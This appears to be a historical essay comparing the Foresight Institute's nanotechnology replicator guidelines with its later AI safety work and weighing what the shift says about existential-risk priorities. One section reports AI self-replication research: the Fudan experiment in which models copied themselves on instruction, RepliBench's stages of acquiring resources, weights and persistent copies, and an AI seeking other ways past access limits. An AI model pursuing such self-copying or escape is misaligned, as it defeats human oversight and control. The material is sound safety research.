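The case for openness is that whoever decides who counts as responsible may favour themselves, and that secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. Some safety tools are worth sharing even with an enemy. Miller, Peterson and Duettmann noted that the United States had offered other nuclear powers its methods for preventing unauthorised launches, because everyone benefits when a rival is less likely to fire a missile by accident.

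The two policies are partly compatible. The guidelines left most finished products unrestricted, and the open-source rule covers only what grantees make, not the most powerful models of the large AI companies. The institute could publish a secure operating system and, without contradiction, want the design for a dangerous replicator kept secret.

The guidelines conflict with the 2026 call's open-source requirement over tools that could help or harm. The call invites projects in automated nanotechnology, which could include software that designs molecular machines. The guidelines would restrict this software as a means of development if it were powerful enough, but a grantee would have to publish it. A program that finds security flaws raises the same problem. The open-source requirement has no stated exception for dangerous results. A sensible compromise would be to publish by default, but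 let reviewers delay or withhold the few results that would help attackers much more than defenders.

Local computing is harder to reconcile with the old rule. Owning a computer does not by itself give someone a dangerous model to run on it, but models are files and can leak. The institute seems to have decided that concentrated power is now a greater danger than wider access. That may be right for today's open models but could become wrong as the models people can run at home improve.

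### Where the analogy fails

A replicator's designer writes its blueprint and can prevent it from copying itself by leaving out a part it needs to do so. Developers of a modern AI model write the training program and choose the data, but they do not write the model's behaviour line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model does well, and nobody can simply find and remove the number that makes it deceptive. Developers can test the model and train it further, but a test covers only the situations they thought to include.

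The old rule against letting replicators evolve, which the scrambled blueprint was meant to enforce, is difficult to apply to AI because machine learning depends on making small changes and keeping those that help. A developer can freeze a finished model but needs this process to make it.

Unlike the replicators in the guidelines, a capable AI may also reason about its limits. A replicator that runs out of its artificial vitamin stops, but an AI that lacks a password might look for another way in, ask a person for help, or pay for access. Designers therefore have to consider what the AI could obtain as well as what they have given it. Formal security helps only with the actions that the proof covers.

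People also have less time to prepare for AI than for nanotechnology. Engineers could simulate a nanomachine, and a defence against it, long before anyone could build either, whereas a good enough simulation of an AI would already be an AI. Researchers can study smaller models first, but those may lack the abilities that make larger ones dangerous.

### The return of self-replication

Self-replication has come back as a warning sign in AI. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and proposed several "red lines" for AI. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. In September 2025 a wider group of public figures and scientists called on governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, and gave autonomous self-replication as an example.

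Copying an AI is easier than copying an assembler in one respect, because no one has to build anything. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. A one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer it in about 19 minutes, close to the 17 minutes Drexler estimated for a replicator to copy itself. If every copy kept making copies at that rate, there would be about a million after six and a quarter hours.

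Like Drexler's calculation, this assumes unlimited supplies. Each copy of the AI needs a powerful computer that is switched on and accessible to it, and there are far fewer of those than carbon atoms. Waste heat, which Freitas hoped would reveal runaway replicators, would be little help in detecting unauthorised AI copies, because a copy running in a data centre heats the building much as any other program does.

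In December 2024 Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two AI systems had copied themselves. One used Meta's Llama 3.1 and the other Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, both with about 70 billion parameters. The researchers connected each model to software that let it operate a computer and told it to replicate. The Llama system produced a separate running copy in 50% of trials, and the Qwen system did so in 90%.

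The paper's title makes the experiment sound more alarming than it was. The systems were following instructions, and they made the copies on a computer that already held the model's files. They did not have to break into another computer, pay for one or avoid being shut down. The experiment still shows that making a copy was no longer a serious obstacle, even for models that anyone could download.

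Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested more of the process in *RepliBench* (2025). They divided it into getting resources, obtaining the model's files, setting up a copy on another computer and keeping it running. They tested five models on 86 tasks in 20 groups. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of the groups, and in nine when only the hardest versions of the tasks counted. The models had trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. The researchers concluded that none of the models was yet a credible threat, but AI has advanced a great deal since then, so the result is not reassuring about the models of late 2026.

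These tests measure a kind of replication that the guidelines would not have counted, because an AI model falls outside Jacobstein's definition of an autonomous replicator. Like a virus, it carries its instructions but relies on machinery that it did not build. A model's ability to replicate itself also comes from ordinary skills that customers want, such as writing programs and managing servers. Developers cannot remove that ability as easily as an engineer could leave out a tape reader, so they depend more on controlling what the model can access.

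No known document traces the AI red lines or tests to the Foresight Guidelines. The closest early connection is *Creating Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which provided the background for the "Guidelines on Friendly AI" from the Singularity Institute, now MIRI. Drexler, then chairman of the Foresight Institute, praised it as helping to fill "one of the greatest remaining blank spots in the picture of humanity's future". His praise shows that he knew and approved of the work, but not that its guidelines borrowed from his institute's. AI researchers also had a more familiar example of runaway copying in computer worms, which had been spreading between machines since the 1980s.

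## Does its change show that the whole field reordered its priorities?

The Foresight Institute's change is not enough on its own to show that the whole field reordered its priorities. People who study existential risk did come to rank AI above molecular nanotechnology, mostly between 2008 and 2020, but the best evidence of that is in their surveys and books. The institute built its AI programme after many of them had turned to AI. New leaders, new donors and the lack of progress towards assemblers could have caused much of its change even if nobody had changed their mind about which danger was worse.

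### The argument from one institute

The institute's history is tempting evidence because it seems to offer a clear before and after. The argument goes like this:

1. The Foresight Institute was the leading organisation on the risks of molecular nanotechnology, and it now spends heavily on AI safety.
2. An organisation of this kind works on whatever its community fears most.
3. Its community therefore used to fear nanotechnology most and now fears AI most.
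4. That community is typical of everyone who studies existential risk, so the whole field changed its ranking.

The claim about spending is true, since at least 41% of the institute's 2024 budget went to AI safety. But the institute did not take that money from work on nanotechnology risk. It published its last guidelines in 2006 and began regular AI meetings in 2017. Between those dates it did little organised work on either danger, apart from a 2010 conference that covered both technologies. If it had compared the two dangers and decided that AI was worse, there should be no gap.

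It is also doubtful that the institute worked on what its community feared most. *Engines of Creation* presented replicators and thinking machines as equally basic threats, but all the safety rules the institute wrote in its first twenty years were for replicators. An organisation's work also depends on what its people know how to do and what it can get funded.

### When AI moved up the list

In April 2001, Nick Bostrom presented an early version of his paper on existential risks to the institute's supporters in Palo Alto. In a post on the institute's website, *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he suggested that a longer version might become a Foresight Institute white paper.

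*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) listed eleven ways in which intelligent life on Earth might suddenly go extinct, roughly in order of probability. Bostrom put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second and a badly programmed superintelligence fourth. Accidental gray goo came sixth, because engineers could prevent it with safeguards much like those in the Foresight Guidelines. A terrorist would not use those safeguards, and Bostrom thought a destructive replicator would be considerably easier to build than a defence against it.

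He gave no probabilities for the items and offered the ranking mainly as a basis for discussion. The ranking also covered only sudden extinction, and a flawed superintelligence appears again in the paper among the "shrieks", outcomes in which an advanced civilisation survives but achieves only a small part of what it could have. Someone who counted both kinds of disaster might have put AI higher than fourth.

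Bostrom nevertheless wanted superintelligence to arrive before nanotechnology. A superintelligence could speed up the design of defences against replicators, while nanotechnology would do little to make a superintelligence safe. He allowed a possible exception if it was important to reach superintelligence by copying human minds, which nanotechnology would make much easier. On this reasoning, a donor who feared nanotechnology most could still sensibly fund AI safety first, so the institute's spending doesn't reliably show what its members fear.

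By 2008 the two dangers were level, at least among the people who attended a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford that July. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported the participants' median guesses for disasters before 2100, including these:

| Cause | At least a million deaths | At least a billion deaths | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
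| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Single biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Single biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

The participants thought nanotechnology weapons more likely than AI to cause a disaster, but their guesses imply that an AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone. They considered extinction ten times as likely from nanotechnology weapons as from a nanotechnology accident, although the institute's engineering rules had dealt mainly with accidents. Sandberg and Bostrom advised taking the results "with a grain of salt". One reason was that they had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero.

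The survey also weakens the argument that one institute's change shows a change across the field. Two years after the last guidelines, people in the field still ranked nanotechnology weapons joint first as a cause of extinction. If the institute had been following their concerns, it would have kept working on the subject.

In his 2013 paper *Existential Risk*, Bostrom still named biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology and machine intelligence together as sources of significant risk. The next year, in his book *Superintelligence*, he argued that a superintelligence would be hard to control and might take over the world to achieve its goals. The book became a bestseller, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates publicly praised it.

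Sandberg (2024) recalled in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that Bostrom started a book about existential risk in general in 2009, and that its chapter on AI kept growing until it became *Superintelligence*. This suggests that Bostrom gave AI more attention because he had studied it more closely, not because he had learned something reassuring about nanotechnology.

Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* clearly ranked AI first, putting the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. Ord gave no separate estimate for nanotechnology. But Bostrom, Sandberg and Ord all worked at the same Oxford institute, so their views are hardly independent.

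In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It did not mention nanotechnology. Many of the signatories had probably never had an opinion about replicators. A field's ranking of risks can also change because new people join, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 100 people study existential risk, and 60 put nanotechnology first while 40 put AI first. If 300 newcomers all put AI first, AI's share rises from 40% to 85%.

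### What else could explain the institute's change?

At least five other explanations are available, and each predicts a somewhat different pattern of dates and spending.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The community came to fear AI more | AI replaces nanotechnology risk soon after the ranking changes | AI meetings began three years after *Superintelligence*, but the guidelines had ended eight years before it |
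| Molecular manufacturing stalled | Work on replicators fades, with no particular replacement | The guidelines ended in 2006, and AI came much later |
| Donors wanted AI safety | AI work starts and grows with the money | Meetings came before the large gifts, and grants came with them |
| New leaders brought the subject | AI work starts soon after they arrive | Hall took over in 2009 and Duettmann joined in 2015; AI events followed in 2010 and 2017 |
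| The institute looks for neglected subjects | It enters early and leaves when others arrive | It left AI governance, but entered AI safety fairly late |
| The programme was always broad | AI has a steady share from 1986, and older work continues | Older work continued, but AI's share rose sharply |

The stalling of molecular manufacturing explains why work on its dangers lost support, but not why the institute turned to AI next. It could equally have moved to biotechnology. The lack of progress also didn't settle whether the technology was feasible. *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a brief review by the funder Open Philanthropy, found little consensus on that question. Drexler and Chris Phoenix thought that a version able to pose substantial risks might be developed in less than a decade, given heavy investment and agreement on how to proceed. The other three experts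 interviewed expected it to take longer.

Open Philanthropy also found that only a few small non-profits were explicitly working on the subject. If the institute was looking for neglected dangers, it should therefore have returned to nanotechnology, since larger organisations had already taken up AI. Importance also counts under Duettmann's rule, so the institute may have judged AI more urgent, but then neglect would not explain the choice. The rule better explains why the institute chose computer security within AI safety than why it chose AI.

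Money explains the programme's growth better than its start, because the institute was still small when it held its first AGI meeting in 2017 and the large gifts for AI safety came years later. The prospect of funding could still have influenced the start. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million in 2017, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, so anyone running a small non-profit in the San Francisco Bay Area could see that AI safety had become easier to fund.

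Leadership is the explanation that best fits the dates, since Duettmann organised the meetings. But the board chooses the president, and a board that promotes a specialist in AI safety may already want more work on AI. Her departure in October 2026 offers a rough test. If the programme depended on her, it will probably shrink soon. If it depended on donors, it will probably last about as long as their donations. If the institute's community fears AI most, its members will probably seek new funding when those donations run out.

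Some participants would deny that the Foresight Institute switched at all. They are right that its founders had broad interests and that nanotechnology never left its programme. Duettmann, in an account of the institute's choices, described it as an early meeting point for people who wanted good futures across many technologies. *40 Years of Foresight*, the institute's page introducing its anniversary film, lists machine intelligence straight after molecular nanotechnology among the subjects the founders took seriously in 1986. No historian seems to have tested the view that there was no switch, and broad interests do not explain why AI safety grew from a sideline to at least two-fifths of spending.

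Drexler remarked in 2018 that advanced nanotechnology and advanced AI had changed places as subjects one could discuss, which suggests that respectability also influenced the shift. He was describing what people could say, which may differ from what they feared. Someone who still worried about replicators in 2018 had good reason to keep quiet, especially after Drexler's dispute with Smalley, so some of AI's lead may come from people's silence about nanotechnology.

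The institute's change is weak evidence about the field because so many other things could have caused it. Suppose the field was equally likely to have reordered its priorities or not, and the institute had a 90% chance of taking up AI if the field had done so and a 60% chance if it had not. Learning that the institute took up AI would then raise the probability that the field had changed from 50% to only 60%. The percentages are invented, but given the donors and the new leaders, the institute's chance of taking up AI without a change in the field cannot have been very low.

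### Three other organisations

Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology in December 2002. They wanted people to use molecular nanotechnology widely while "effective administration" limited malicious uses (Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, 2003). The center focused more narrowly on the dangers of nanotechnology than the Foresight Institute ever did, and it does not seem to have moved to AI. Phoenix was still its research director in August 2014, when he discussed catastrophic risks from nanotechnology with an interviewer for the charity evaluator GiveWell (*A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014*, 2014). Anyone who judged the field by this center alone would have concluded that its priorities had not changed.

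The Singularity Institute, now MIRI, had no need to switch to AI, because Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in July 2000 to create a friendly, self-improving AI. In an interview with GiveWell (2011), its staff put its expenses at about $500,000 a year. That was a small budget, but nearly four times what the Foresight Institute had spent in 2010. In 2020 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $7.7 million over two years.

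The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, at first worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, not nanotechnology. According to Sandberg, it began turning to AI around January 2011, when it held its first conference on the subject, and it hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012.

This is better evidence of a real change of mind than anything in the Foresight Institute's history, because it came before most of the money. Up to 2016, about 60% of the Oxford institute's funding came from the university's Martin School, 20% from the insurer Amlin and 20% from private donors. Open Philanthropy then gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Sandberg also described a policy much like Duettmann's, of finding a neglected topic, showing that progress was possible, and moving on once others had taken it up. AI safety fitted that policy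 much better in 2011 than in 2017.

Drexler also worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, calls him an early hire who stayed until it closed in April 2024. Yet Sandberg's history of the institute has sections on biological risk, AI, brain emulation and digital minds, but none on nanotechnology. Drexler had not given up the subject. In September 2016, according to Open Philanthropy's *Dr. Adam Marblestone, MIT Synthetic Neurobiology Group and MIT Media Lab* (2016), he was discussing how to fund a molecular 3D printer. He began writing his report on AI services at about the same time.

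Of these four organisations, only the Foresight Institute went from writing rules for nanotechnology to funding AI safety. The field seems to have changed mainly because organisations concerned with AI grew and attracted new people, while those concerned with nanotechnology stayed small.

### Did the institute lead or follow?

The Foresight Institute was an early host to people thinking about AI and existential risk. Yudkowsky rushed to release a new version of *Coding a Transhuman AI*, a design for a self-improving machine, in time for Foresight's May 2000 gathering, two months before he and his colleagues founded the Singularity Institute. Bostrom tried out his list of existential risks on Foresight's supporters in spring 2001. Foresight held its conference on molecular manufacturing and AGI in January 2010, a year before the Oxford institute's first conference on AI.

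Foresight's own programme mostly followed work that others had started. Its regular AGI meetings began six years after the Oxford institute started hiring AI safety researchers. It began making AI safety grants in 2023, eight years after the Future of Life Institute awarded its first AI grants, which included $1.8 million for the Oxford researchers. Foresight was even later to brain emulation. Its 2023 meeting came 15 years after Sandberg and Bostrom published a technical roadmap, and Sandberg describes it as a follow-on to a workshop held in 2007, the year before the roadmap.
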